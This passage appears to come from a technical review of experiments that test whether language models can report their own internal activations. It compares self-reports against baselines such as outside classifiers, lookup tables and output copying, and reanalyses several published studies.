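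Gurnee and colleagues used 90 two-step questions to test which part of a probe direction the model uses, which correlation cannot show. They built a probe for each unspoken intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it through different clues, then subtracting the average over all the concepts. Lens directions could express only about 10 to 15 per cent of the probe direction's variance, but swapping that part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the experimenters also held the concept's lens directions at their original values. The small part therefore had most of the effect on the answer, but the probe's reading comes from the whole direction, so the large remainder may determine most of the label.

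Other methods find directions without labels. Principal component analysis picks the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. According to Barez and colleagues, Elman applied it in 1991 to a simple recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. The calculation doesn't use the output, but a component will follow the output if the next-word prediction is what varies most. Gurnee and colleagues found that lens directions explained at most 10 per cent of the variance in activations, beyond what random directions explained. This suggests that the leading components often describe something other than the output, though any particular component could still follow it.

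The same goes for sparse autoencoder features, which Tang and colleagues used as labels. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of such features aligned with the J-space, and that the rest were mostly low-level features for syntax and bookkeeping. A label from an aligned feature may amount to a word the model is ready to output, but the other features don't translate so simply into words. An experimenter who pools both kinds could mistake success on the aligned features for success on all of them.

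### Which expert the layer selected

Some labels have no direct reading as a word. In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward part of a layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The experimenter can use the top-scoring expert as the label:

$$z = \arg\max_i\,(R_l h_l)_i$$

The router matrix $R_l$ has one row for each expert and is separate from $W_U$. If the correct answer is "expert 12", a model that repeats "Paris" gets it wrong. An untrained model also has no basis for connecting the number 12 with that expert, so training has to teach the numbering as well as the report.

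The output may still help a reporter find the answer. The router and the final prediction both depend on the same residual stream, and the chosen expert's update to that stream can change the word scores. If expert 12 usually handles positions where a city name comes next, a model can learn to answer "12" whenever its prediction is a city. To measure this, an experimenter can train a classifier to predict the expert from the output distribution. Suppose a layer selects each of its eight experts equally often, so the label has three bits of uncertainty. If the classifier reduces this to one bit, two-thirds of the label's information is available from the output, even though the output isn't part of the label's formula. The current token might reveal even more, so the experimenter also needs to test how well the text predicts the expert.

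The table lists what each formula builds in, together with a check for what the formula leaves open.

| Label | Link to the output by construction | Check it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, last layer | Identical to the output distribution | Whether an outsider can predict the word from the transcript |
| Logit lens, earlier layer | Its score is one term in the final score | How often the label differs from the model's top prediction |
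| Tuned lens | Researchers fit it to match the output | How often the label differs from the top prediction, and how well the bias alone predicts the label |
| Jacobian lens | Selects words that the state tends to bring into present or later text | How often the label differs from the top prediction, and whether swapping the concept changes the model's answer |
| Probe trained on outside labels | None, but the output may predict the same property | Whether the probe follows the truth or the model on items that the model gets wrong |
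| Probe trained on the model's answers | The output is the training target | How often the probe and the answer differ on new items |
| Principal component or sparse autoencoder feature | None | Correlation with the scores of likely output words, over the training texts |
| Selected expert | None | How well a classifier can predict the expert from the output distribution |

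## Labels that an outsider can predict from the text

To measure how well someone could guess a label by reading the text, an experimenter has to give the text to an outsider and compare the outsider's score with the self-reporting model's. The outsider can be a simple classifier or a second language model. Examining the label's formula can reveal a built-in link to the output, but not how accurate the outsider's guesses will be.

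### A classifier that sees only the words

The simplest outsider is a linear classifier trained on layer-0 embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for its tokens before the first layer runs. A token has the same embedding in every sentence, so the vector for "bank" is the same beside "river" as beside "loan". The experimenter usually averages the embeddings over the sentence, which discards word order. The classifier can detect a word like "hated", but it gets identical input from "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

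If this input-only baseline matches the model's score, the later activations aren't needed to reach that score. If it scores lower, the result is less informative, because the baseline is weak and a better method might still predict the label from the text. The comparison is fair only if the classifier and the model learn from the same number of labelled examples and are both tested on new texts.

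### Reporting activations from examples

Singh and colleagues used this baseline to recheck a well-developed claim of self-report. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had concluded that language models can learn to report their own activations. They did not fine-tune the models, which came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had to learn the task from examples in the prompt.

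The texts were 1,200 short first-person descriptions of acceptable or unacceptable behaviour, from a dataset called ETHICS. Li and colleagues used half of them to choose directions in the residual stream and the other half for the task. To label a sentence, they averaged the vectors after layer l over its tokens, measured the average along a direction w, and compared the result with the median θ:

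$$z = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \cdot \bar{h}_l \ge \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

One direction came from a probe trained to predict the dataset's moral labels. The others were principal components, from the first to the 512th.

The prompt presented each sentence as something the model had just said, followed by its label, and described the label as a score of the model's "brain" activation. The prompt ended with a new sentence after up to several hundred such pairs, and the experimenters checked whether the model ranked "0" or "1" higher as the next token.

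Llama-3.1-8B became more accurate with more examples. It learned the moral direction fastest and did better on early principal components than on late ones. A linear classifier with full access to the activations did much better than the model. Li and colleagues inferred that models can monitor a small part of their activation space, and called this part a "metacognitive space".

The prompt always included the sentence being labelled, so a model could work out from the examples that "1" goes with acceptable behaviour and then judge the new sentence as any reader would. Li and colleagues knew that the probe's labels correlated with the dataset's moral labels, but argued that only the probe's labels are internally accessible to the model. This doesn't remove the problem, because a model can tell that cheating is wrong without having seen the dataset's label for it. They also wrote that they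 did not claim to show abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples. In their view, the method's advantage is that it specifies exactly which internal quantity the model has to report.

Nobody chose the principal components for their meaning, so they look like a better test. Singh and colleagues therefore trained layer-0 classifiers to predict the principal-component labels for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. They drew 500 sentences at a time, trained each classifier on 100 to 400 of them, and tested it on the rest. For the first component, the classifiers matched or beat the models' own accuracy at every training size. Singh and colleagues report similar results for other components. For the 70B model, a classifier could predict the first component's label almost perfectly from the averaged word embeddings.

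So a model can get these scores without access to its later activations. The scores don't show whether Llama relied on the words, because two predictors can be equally accurate while getting different examples right. An experimenter could check by adding the model's report to the classifier's input, as in conditional probing. If the predictions improved, the report would contain information that the averaged words lack. That information could still come from grammar or word order, so the next step would be to try a classifier that can use both. Singh and colleagues similarly don't claim that every version of this task must fail.

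### What shuffled labels can show

For the moral direction, Singh and colleagues used a different control, keeping the sentences but randomly shuffling their moral labels before training the probe. Each sentence still had a definite reading along the resulting direction, but that reading was unrelated to morality. On labels from this direction, the models' accuracy fell close to the majority baseline, the score for always giving the more common answer.

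This is good evidence that the earlier success depended on the meaning of the sentences. It is much weaker evidence that the models cannot access their activations, because a shuffled-label direction may be hard to report even with that access.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that the probe is a linear discriminant, which finds the direction that best separates the averages of two groups, and that it has many more training examples than dimensions. Once the labels are shuffled, the averages differ only by chance. With n examples, half in each group, their difference δ has covariance 4Σ/n, where Σ is the covariance of the activations, and the probe's weights are $w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$. Consider a principal component k whose variance is $\lambda_k$. Its average contribution to the variance of the probe's reading is

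$$\mathbb{E}[w_k^2]\,\lambda_k = \frac{4}{n\lambda_k}\,\lambda_k = \frac{4}{n}$$

The variance $\lambda_k$ cancels, so a tiny component contributes as much as a large one. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the first 32 components together would supply less than 1 per cent of the reading's variance. If the components vary independently and roughly follow a bell curve, a model that could read those 32 perfectly and nothing else would get about 53 per cent of the labels right. Li and colleagues found that models could report the early components most easily, so a model with the limited access they describe would fail this control.

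Singh and colleagues fitted their probes to 900 sentences, fewer than the number of dimensions, so the probes could not have spread the reading quite as evenly as in the calculation above. After a reviewer raised the shortage of examples as a concern, the team repeated the experiment with enough sentences on a Qwen model that accepts longer prompts. Accuracy on the shuffled labels was low again, which settles the reviewer's concern. The calculation fits this larger sample better than the original one.

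The model also has to discover the direction from the examples. Singh and colleagues note that such a direction "could in principle be predicted perfectly", which is true of an observer who already knows what the direction is. Imagine instead an observer who sees every activation but has to learn the direction from N labelled sentences, and who classifies a new sentence by comparing it with the average of each group. If K independent components contribute equally to the label, the observer's accuracy is roughly

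$$1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \pi K / 2N}}\right)$$

With 499 examples, this gives 90 per cent when K is 32 but 59 per cent when K is 4,096, so an observer with complete access would do little better than chance on a direction that depends on every component.

The control needs a reference score, which the experimenter can get by training a linear classifier on the real activations, using the same labelled examples that the model sees in its prompt. If the classifier succeeds and the model fails, the model either has no access to the information or cannot use it for this task. If both fail, the task was too hard to test access. It would also help to use directions that depend on a few large components but that layer-0 classifiers cannot predict.

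### Labels for competing beliefs

The second reanalysis concerned a label that seems harder to guess. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens inside a model when a prompt contradicts a fact it learned in training. One prompt states that, according to *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, Fiat made the Infiniti QX, and then asks who made it. The correct answer is Nissan. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the experimenters measure how strongly its activations represent "Nissan" and "Fiat" along the way.

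To do this they copy an activation vector into a second run of the model, on the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", where it replaces the vector for "x". The model continues the text. If the word "Nissan" appears in any continuation, across several layers at which they insert the vector, that vector scores 1 for Nissan, and otherwise 0. They call the average score over all layers and all steps of the reasoning g the belief dominance of the answer b:

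$$\mathrm{BD}(g,b) = \frac{1}{|g|\,L}\sum_i\sum_l \psi(h_i^l, b)$$

Here $\psi$ is the score of 0 or 1, L is the number of layers, and |g| is the number of steps. For the self-report task, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues sorted these averages into three clusters and asked each model to predict the cluster from 30 examples in its prompt. The models often did well above chance, and the researchers concluded that models can monitor and report their own beliefs.

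Singh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the layer-0 embeddings of two names. One version used the subject of the question and the false answer (Infiniti QX and Fiat), and the other used the true and false answers (Nissan and Fiat). Neither used the rest of the prompt, so their inputs didn't indicate that the prompt contained a false claim. Llama 3-70B had scored 0.46 on the true answer's dominance, and the first classifier scored 0.50. The gap is small, and each score varied by 0.02 or 0.03 between repetitions.

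The clusters differ in size, so Singh and colleagues also give scores for test sets with equal numbers from each cluster. A constant answer would score 0.33 on these.

| Model and label | Model's self-report | Classifier: subject and false answer | Classifier: true and false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B, dominance of true answer | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3-70B, dominance of false answer | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
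| Gemma 3-27B, dominance of true answer | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3-27B, dominance of false answer | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The classifiers trained on half of a 900-item set, while the models saw only 30 examples, a difference the table doesn't show. With 30 examples, the classifiers might well have lost. So although the comparison is poor evidence that reading the names works better than whatever the models did, it is strong evidence that the label can be partly predicted from the names, which is enough to undermine the claim that success requires access.

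Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers detect something as simple as how common a name is. Models recall facts about well-known things more reliably, and they may also be less likely to change their answers when a prompt contradicts those facts. The output may also help an outsider predict the label, because Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found that belief dominance predicts the model's final answer. An outsider who saw both the names and that answer should predict the label more accurately than one who saw only the names.

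The original study included a causal check. When the experimenters added a vector for the false answer to the model's activations, the model predicted a higher dominance for the false answer and a lower one for the true answer. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took this as support for monitoring. Singh and colleagues reply that the model may be estimating dominance from the two names, in which case changing the representation of one name would also change the estimate. Either process would produce this shift, so the check can't distinguish between them. Singh and colleagues thank two of the original researchers for sharing their data and helping to refine the critique.

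### Another model as the outsider

A second language model can follow word order, grammar and argument, so its failure to predict a label from the text is stronger evidence than a classifier's failure. In an experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues, a model predicted its own behaviour (self-prediction) better than a second, stronger model did (cross-prediction).

Singh and colleagues point out that self-simulation could explain the first model's advantage. Suppose someone asks a model whether its answer to a riddle would begin with a vowel. The model can work out the answer internally, as it would if asked the riddle, and then check the first letter. The outsider can't do this because it would solve the riddle its own way. This meets the requirement for privileged access, but the model has only produced an answer and examined it. The equivalent in self-report training would be a model that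 works out "Paris" again and reports that, without consulting layer 17. Self-prediction can therefore beat cross-prediction even on a label that is fully circular with respect to the output.

Belinda Li and four colleagues made a similar comparison in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). They fine-tuned models to describe the features inside a network and the causal structure of its computation, and found that models explain their own internals better than other models do. Singh and colleagues think this follows from the architecture. A model already computes in its own activation space, while a different model first has to learn how that space corresponds to its own. The advantage could come from skipping that step, so it doesn't show that the model has a special way of examining its own processing. It still gives trainers who want good explanations a reason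 to use the model itself.

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues tried to remove every clue an outsider could use. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person weighed five attributes of a product, such as a flat or a refrigerator, according to random numbers that never appeared in the training data. According to Singh and colleagues, the models could later report how heavily they weighted each attribute. Their reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. Before training, when the models could only guess what people usually care about, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

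The models gave these reports in a separate conversation, so they couldn't infer the weights from choices they had just made. Someone could still estimate the weights by asking a model for many more choices, as the experimenters did. The training may also have stored a description of the preferences alongside the preferences themselves, a form of causal bypassing that Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge.

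### Separating skill from access

When an outsider does worse than the model, the outsider may just be less skilled at the task. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that measures this difference in skill, though it tested control rather than report. A model wrote a sentence, received a score computed from activations, and tried to raise or lower the score over 20 turns.

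Li and colleagues also asked models to control their activations by writing a sentence that would get a particular label. Aoki and colleagues objected that a model could succeed by writing something obviously kind, since a moral sentence tends to produce the activations that a morality probe detects. Baldelli and colleagues tested this objection by separating the writer of the sentences from the subject, the model whose activations determined the score. Each of five models wrote sentences for all five subjects, including itself.

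They then estimated how skilled each writer was (a) and how easily each subject's scores moved (b), using only the pairs in which writer and subject were different models. With m as the average effect over those pairs, the effect that they expected a model S to have on its own scores was

$$m + a_S + b_S$$

An effect clearly above this level would suggest that the model used access to its own activations when choosing what to write. This approach also partly answers the objection that outsiders fail because they are less capable, since it accounts for each writer's skill.

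By the last turn, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points on a 100-point scale, and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own by 11. The other three models moved theirs by no more than a point. But Gemma and Qwen moved the other subjects' scores by similar amounts, and no model's effect on itself was significantly above the estimate. Because only two models could move scores, the experiment might have missed a modest advantage in moving one's own. It does show that a large effect on a model's own activations need not involve access to them.

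Baldelli and colleagues chose 36 of the 42 scores because their relation to the text was not obvious. These included directions built from minor principal components and directions that a separate sentence encoder couldn't reconstruct from the words. Outside writers still learned which sentences changed the scores, so an experimenter who thinks a label is too obscure to guess should test whether an outsider can predict it.

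In a second experiment, the subject had to repeat one fixed sentence while the scores came in, so its choice of words could not explain any effect. Seven of ten models showed no control. Two Qwen models moved their scores by 1.8 and 1.1 points in the intended direction, and Gemma-4-31B by 0.4. Aoki and colleagues had earlier tried a similar task with four Llama and Qwen models and found significant effects in 45 of 120 settings. All the effects were small, and many came from a single model, Qwen3-8B. They stress that failure on their task does not rule out the ability. The small remaining effects suggest that an outsider can account for most, but not all, of a model's success.

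### Emotion ratings in conversation

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, asked whether a model's ratings of its own mood follow its internal state over a conversation. Their main model, LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, held 40 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played a user with everyday concerns such as meal planning or a job negotiation. After each turn, the experimenters asked LLaMA to rate its happiness, or another state, from 0 to 9.

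Martorell and Bianchi took the labels from linear probes for four pairs of opposites, which they call wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They trained the probes on contrasting texts and averaged the readings over the tokens of the model's latest reply and over five neighbouring layers.

The model's top-ranked rating was nearly always one of a few numbers, so they used the whole distribution instead. If P(i) is the probability of the digit i, relative to the other digits, the rating is

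$$\mathbb{E}[\text{rating}] = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i\,P(i)$$

Rank correlations between these ratings and the probe readings ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, depending on the state. A steadily rising or falling curve fitted to the ratings explained between 12 and 54 per cent of the variance. In LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, it explained close to 93 per cent at best.

Several precautions rule out simple artefacts. Martorell and Bianchi took the probe reading before the rating question appeared, so its wording couldn't influence the reading. They asked each question separately, so the model couldn't see and repeat its earlier ratings. They also generated every conversation in full before asking for any ratings.

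A reader of the transcript might still give much the same ratings as the model. The probe reading is an average over the words of the model's reply, which the reader can also see. A probe trained on contrasting texts is likely to respond to their tone, and a reader can notice tone too. If the model writes cheerfully about a recipe and flatly about a tax form, the probe reading, the model's rating and the reader's rating could all rise and fall together.

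To test this, an experimenter could give the transcripts to a different model of similar ability and ask how happy the assistant seems at each turn. A copy of the original model would be a poor outsider because it would recompute nearly the same activations as it read the text. A layer-0 classifier could serve as a second check if the experimenter trained and tested it on different conversations. Ten turns of one conversation share a topic and style, so a classifier trained on some of them could recognise the rest.

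The experimenter would then ask what the self-report adds to the outsider's rating. Let s be the self-report, p the probe reading and t the outsider's rating. The partial correlation between s and p, which removes what each has in common with t, is

$$r_{sp\cdot t} = \frac{r_{sp} - r_{st}\,r_{pt}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{st}^2)(1 - r_{pt}^2)}}$$

Suppose the self-report and the outsider's rating each have a correlation of 0.6 with the probe, and 0.8 with each other. The partial correlation between the self-report and the probe, controlling for the outsider's rating, is then 0.25, so most of the apparent self-knowledge would be available to anyone who read the conversation. Even the remaining 0.25 might come from cues in the text that this outsider missed.

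Martorell and Bianchi define introspection as a causal link between the report and the internal state, so an outsider that could predict the labels from the text would not refute their claim. But it would weaken their practical case. They recommend self-reports as a way to follow a model's states without examining its internals, and there would be little reason to ask the model if a second one could get the same information from the transcript.

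Their evidence for the causal link comes from steering, which means adding a probe's direction to the activations during a run. They replayed the conversations at several steering strengths, and the ratings moved steadily in the expected direction. A reader who saw the same transcript each time would have no reason to change the rating, so the text alone can't explain the shift. This shows that the ratings respond when an experimenter changes the state. In an ordinary conversation, however, the model might still base its rating mostly on the tone of what it has written. Steering could also make a high number more likely simply because cheerful text tends to contain cheerful answers. A similar objection applies to Lindsey's injected thoughts.

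## Comparing the report with the output and with simple guessing

An experimenter can detect many circular labels without recruiting a second model or changing any activations. The run that produces the label also produces the output, and simple guessing strategies need only a count of past labels. The cheapest procedure has four steps:

1. Find the most common label and score a reporter that always gives it.
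2. From the training items, list the most common label for each combination of token and question, and score a reporter that looks up its answers in this table.
3. Score a reporter that always answers with what the model's final output implies. This is the output-copying baseline.
4. Pick out the disagreement items, where the label and the output imply different answers, and score the self-reporting model on those alone.

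### The most common answer

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, apply the first step to questions about a model's behaviour. For example, they ask a model whether an edit to a prompt would change its answer, then run the original and edited prompts to check. In one case, they added a misleading sentence to a school maths problem. GPT-5.5 predicted that its answer would stay the same, but the answer changed from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials.

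If such edits change a model's answer on only 5 per cent of items, the model can score 0.95 by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a "dummy predictor", which uses the distribution of correct answers but ignores the individual item. It gives the most common answer on multiple-choice questions and the average on numerical ones. For a model whose answers change half the time, the dummy score is only 0.5, so two models with the same raw score can differ greatly in skill.

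Subtraction has a drawback when the baseline is high. With a baseline of 0.95, even a perfect reporter gains only 0.05. Dividing by the room for improvement corrects this:

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A perfect reporter then scores 1 whatever the baseline, and one that only matches the baseline scores 0. A positive score still doesn't establish that the model has access to its internal states. Zeng and colleagues point out that a model could also succeed by using cues in the prompt or general knowledge of how language models behave.

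For yes-or-no reports, it also helps to check how often the model answers "yes" when the truth is "no". Geiping gave his trained models a version of Lindsey's test for injected thoughts. Before training, the main model never reported an injection. After training on questions about its output, it reported one in 20.6 per cent of the trials with an injection and 34.9 per cent of the trials without one. It had become more likely to answer "yes" without getting better at telling the two kinds of trial apart.

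### A lookup table for tokens

Many self-report questions are about one token, such as "Which expert did layer 5 select at 'bank'?" A lookup table answers with the expert that layer 5 selected most often at "bank" in the training items. The table resembles the layer-0 classifiers that Singh and colleagues used, but it is cruder because it uses only one word instead of the whole sentence.

The table is a natural baseline for routing questions because a router may respond mainly to the token itself. *OpenMoE* (2024), a study of open mixture-of-experts models, found that routing was independent of context for most tokens. A reporter could answer many questions about such a model from memory, without access to the router. But the table would make some mistakes, because the newline character was among the most frequent tokens of at least nine experts.

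A lookup table can also score badly because it has too little data. For a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 22 layers of experts, the table needs about 2.8 million entries for a single routing question. Rare tokens will have one training example or none. A low score may therefore understate how much the token reveals.

### Copying the output

For the output-copying baseline, the experimenter computes each answer from the model's final scores at the token in question. If the question is about the third-ranked word at layer 17, the baseline answer is the third-ranked word in the final prediction. If it is about the entropy at layer 17, the baseline answer is the final entropy. Computing these answers requires the whole output distribution, not just the emitted word.

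Expert numbers have no direct counterpart in the output, so the experimenter can build another lookup table for them, this time keyed by the word the model predicts. For numerical labels, the experimenter has to decide how large a gap counts as a disagreement. Entropies of 3.1 and 3.2 bits are practically the same, while 3 and 7 are clearly different.

Suppose an experimenter asks 1,000 questions about the top-ranked word at layer 17, and the label matches the model's final prediction on 900 of them. Model A has learned only to repeat its prediction. Model B uses layer 17 and is right 85 per cent of the time, whether or not the label matches the prediction.

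| Reporter | Correct where label and output agree | Correct where they disagree | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, copies the output | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% |
| Model B, uses layer 17 | 765 of 900 | 85 of 100 | 85% |

Model A has the higher overall accuracy, although it has no access to layer 17 beyond that layer's effect on the output. A trainer who chose by overall accuracy would keep Model A and discard the other model, which can do the task.

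Accuracy on disagreement items can also mislead when reported on its own. If a label has only two possible values, a reporter that always gives the opposite of the output gets all 100 disagreement items right and the other 900 wrong. Averaging the accuracy on the two groups of items reveals the problem, because this reporter scores only 50 per cent, the same as Model A, while Model B scores 85 per cent.

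When the labels are words, a reporter can avoid the output's first choice by giving its second choice. In the upper layers, the lens's top word may often be that second choice. Before treating success on disagreement items as evidence of access, the experimenter should therefore check how many of them a reporter would get right by always copying the output's second choice.

The text can also reveal the answer, as it does with "France" in the Eiffel Tower example. The most useful items are those that the lookup table and both copiers get wrong, though a better reader of the text might still get them right.

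The label and the output may disagree on few items. If they match on 98 per cent of ordinary sentences, 1,000 sentences yield only 20 disagreements. A score of 10 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate from about 30 to 70 per cent. The experimenter can collect more sentences or look for texts that produce disagreement more often. Questions with an unspoken intermediate step are good for this if the step is hard to guess.

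### Wrong labels among the disagreement items

Wrong labels also tend to be concentrated among the disagreement items. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 labels are wrong because a probe misclassified the state. On most items the true state matches the output, so a wrong label usually creates a false disagreement. If all 50 errors do this, half of the 100 disagreement items have the wrong label.

A model that reported its state perfectly would then score 95 per cent overall but only 50 per cent on the disagreement items. If q is the share of disagreement items with wrong labels, and the model never happens to give the wrong label itself, then

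$$\text{observed accuracy} = (1 - q) \times \text{true accuracy}$$

If q is one half, Model B's 85 per cent would fall to about 43. A model that was right only 43 per cent of the time would get the same score on a set with no wrong labels. The experimenter can't tell the two models apart without an estimate of q.

One way to estimate the error rate in the labels is to compute each label more than once. Geiping found that small differences in rounding can change which expert a router selects when the software processes the same text in a different batch. For his main model, the resulting error rate was mostly below 1 per cent. A rate of 1 per cent would produce 10 wrong labels in 1,000 items, and those 10 could make up a tenth of a disagreement set of 100.

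Repeating the measurement doesn't reveal systematic errors. A probe that labels sarcasm as praise will do so every time. A model can learn from the text which sentences the probe mislabels, and so match the wrong labels without using its internal state. Training a second probe on different texts and keeping only the items that both probes label the same way would remove some of these errors. But those items are probably easier than average, so a high score on them may not hold for the rest.

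The problem is worse for probes than for lenses and routers. If the question asks which word ranks highest under the lens at layer 17, the lens reading is correct by definition. Errors arise when an experimenter treats that word as the concept the model was using.

### Geiping's twelve questions

Geiping's study covers enough kinds of label to show how much these baselines matter. His main model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, has 24 layers, 22 of which have 32 experts each and use four per token. He drew the training texts from about 1.25 million prompts and held out others for testing. He computed each label in the same pass as the loss, so that it described the current weights.

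The twelve question types fall into three groups of four. One routing question asks which expert a layer selected, and three related ones ask about rank, share and "partner". The output questions ask for the word at a given rank in the final prediction, the strongest prediction other than the word that followed, the probability of the word that followed, and the entropy. Three of the lens questions ask for the word at a given rank, the probability of the next word and the entropy, all under the logit lens at a given layer. The fourth asks for the decision depth, which is the earliest layer from which the final top prediction stayed ranked first.

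Geiping used the lookup table in training as well as evaluation. A running table recorded the most common label for each combination of token, question type and details such as the layer. Whenever the table predicted the label correctly, the loss for that item counted a tenth as much. The model therefore gained little from memorising which answer usually goes with a token.

This works less well the more often the table is right. In the evaluation, the table was right on 19.0 per cent of basic routing questions and 76.5 per cent of lens probability questions. If it was right as often in training, the items it could answer carried only about 2 per cent of the total weight for basic routing, but still about a quarter for lens probability.

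The weighting also makes scores on the items that the table gets wrong harder to interpret. Suppose a layer sends a token to expert 12 in 60 per cent of cases, to expert 7 in 30 per cent, and to various others in the rest. If the loss for expert 12 counts a tenth as much, a model that uses only the token does best by answering "7". This answer is right 30 per cent of the time overall, but 75 per cent of the time on the items that the table gets wrong. A high score on those items is therefore convincing only if the overall score is also well above the table's, because a model that uses only the token can't beat a well-filled table overall.

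The results below are percentages of correct answers after the first stage of training, with a separate model for each group of questions. The last column covers only the items that the lookup table gets wrong, which Geiping calls "non-modal".

| Question | Most common answer | Lookup table | Trained model | Trained model, non-modal items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 7.4 | 19.0 | 65.1 | 54.1 |
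| Routing rank | 5.1 | 8.6 | 29.6 | 29.5 |
| Routing share | 4.8 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Routing partner | 19.8 | 19.8 | 39.9 | 30.5 |
| Output: word at a given rank | 5.5 | 9.1 | 37.0 | 33.3 |
| Output: token alternative | 6.0 | 14.1 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Output: probability | 26.3 | 26.3 | 36.5 | 26.1 |
| Output: entropy | 18.8 | 21.8 | 50.8 | 45.6 |
| Lens: word at a given rank (top-k) | 1.5 | 2.3 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
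| Lens: probability | 76.1 | 76.5 | 77.3 | not given |
| Lens: entropy | 13.9 | 18.8 | 22.9 | 19.2 |
| Decision depth | 33.5 | 40.2 | 41.4 | 34.2 |

### What the scores show

The basic routing question gives the best evidence that a model learned more than which answer goes with which token. The model scored 65.1 per cent against the table's 19.0, which closes 57 per cent of the gap between the table and a perfect score. A model trained on this question alone scored 71.7 per cent, and 70.2 per cent on the non-modal items. These scores are far too high for a reporter that knew only the token, unless the table had far too little data.

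The source of the extra information is less clear. The surrounding words may help to predict the expert, and the table doesn't include them. Classifiers given the whole sentence or the output distribution could show how much of the gap this information explains. Even if the model were more accurate than both classifiers, its reports might depend on other activations that vary with the router's choice, as the neuron reports of Tang and colleagues apparently did. Geiping's tests of routing reports on near-ties between experts and on routing he had altered address this question more directly.

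The highest score in the table, 77.3 per cent on the lens-probability questions, is the least informative, because always giving the most common answer would have scored 76.1. That answer is presumably 0, since answers are whole-number percentages and the lens at a middle layer gives most words almost no probability. The model closed only 3 per cent of the gap between the lookup table's score and a perfect score.

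The model scored 41.4 per cent on decision depth, barely above the table's 40.2, but it wasn't just repeating the table's answers. It got about a third of the non-modal items right, and repeating the table would have got all of them wrong. The model could have had some access to the layers, or it could have given the second most common depth for some tokens. Its overall score is too close to the table's to show which explanation is right.

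The lens questions about ranked words have a stranger result. The model scored 12.4 per cent overall but only 1.9 per cent on non-modal items. Taken at face value, nearly all its success came from items that the table could answer. But the table was right on only 2.3 per cent of items. Even if the model got every one of those right, its overall score on the same test set could be no higher than

$$2.3 + 0.977 \times 1.9 \approx 4.2 \text{ per cent}$$

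The basic routing score has a smaller discrepancy of the same kind. The other figures allow an overall score of at most about 62.8 per cent, but the printed score is 65.1. For routing share, the printed overall score is too low. It is 6.0 per cent, but the non-modal score requires at least 7.2. Geiping doesn't explain these discrepancies, and the columns probably don't describe a single test set.

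He doesn't give the number of test questions either, but the percentages suggest it was small. For routing rank, the non-modal scores from four training runs are 29.5, 25.0, 22.7 and 20.5, which match 13, 11, 10 and 9 correct answers out of 44. The corresponding lens scores for ranked words, 1.9, 3.7, 3.8 and 7.7, fit one, two, two and four correct answers out of 52 to 54. The overall scores fit samples of about 250 questions per type. If the table was right on only 8.6 per cent of routing-rank questions, about 230 of those 250 should have been non-modal, far more than 44. The non-modal scores most likely come from a separate, smaller sample.

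If that is right, the 1.9 per cent is one correct answer. A model with a true success rate of 10 per cent would get no more than one right out of 53 about one time in 40. Chance could therefore explain part of the mismatch, though the sample would have to be rather unlucky. Alternatively, Geiping may have used the running table from training to decide which items were non-modal, and that table may have differed from the one behind the 2.3 per cent. Until he publishes the counts, we can't rely on the 1.9 per cent to show that the model was guessing from the token, or on the 12.4 per cent to show that it wasn't.

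The sample size matters for the smaller differences too. With about 250 questions, the 1.2-percentage-point gap on lens probability between the model's accuracy and that of always giving the most common answer amounts to three questions.

### The missing baseline

Geiping compares his models with a uniform guess, the most common answer and the lookup table. He has no output-copying baseline for the lens questions, and neither the table nor the reduced loss can replace one. In the Eiffel Tower example, the question is about the token "is" at layer 17. Many different words follow "is", so the lookup table is unlikely to list "Paris" there. If the lens reading is "Paris", the item counts as non-modal and keeps its full weight in training, even though a model that repeats its final prediction answers it correctly.

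Copying could plausibly explain the 12.4 per cent. Geiping's output model named the word at a given rank in its final prediction 37.0 per cent of the time. Suppose the lens model could report the final ranking equally well and used it to answer every lens question. It would score about 12.4 per cent if the lens and the output had the same word at the given rank on a third of the items. It might need fewer matches, because the items on which the layers agree are probably also the easiest to report. Geiping doesn't say how often the layers agree, but he could calculate it from the passes he already runs.

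Another of his results is also consistent with copying. After the second stage of training, the model trained only on lens questions scored 13.9 per cent on ranked words, while a model trained on all twelve question types scored 16.2 per cent, even though joint training lowered most of the other scores. A model trained to report its output may have more to copy when it answers a lens question. But it may also have become better at reading intermediate layers, and with samples of about 250 questions, the difference could easily be chance.

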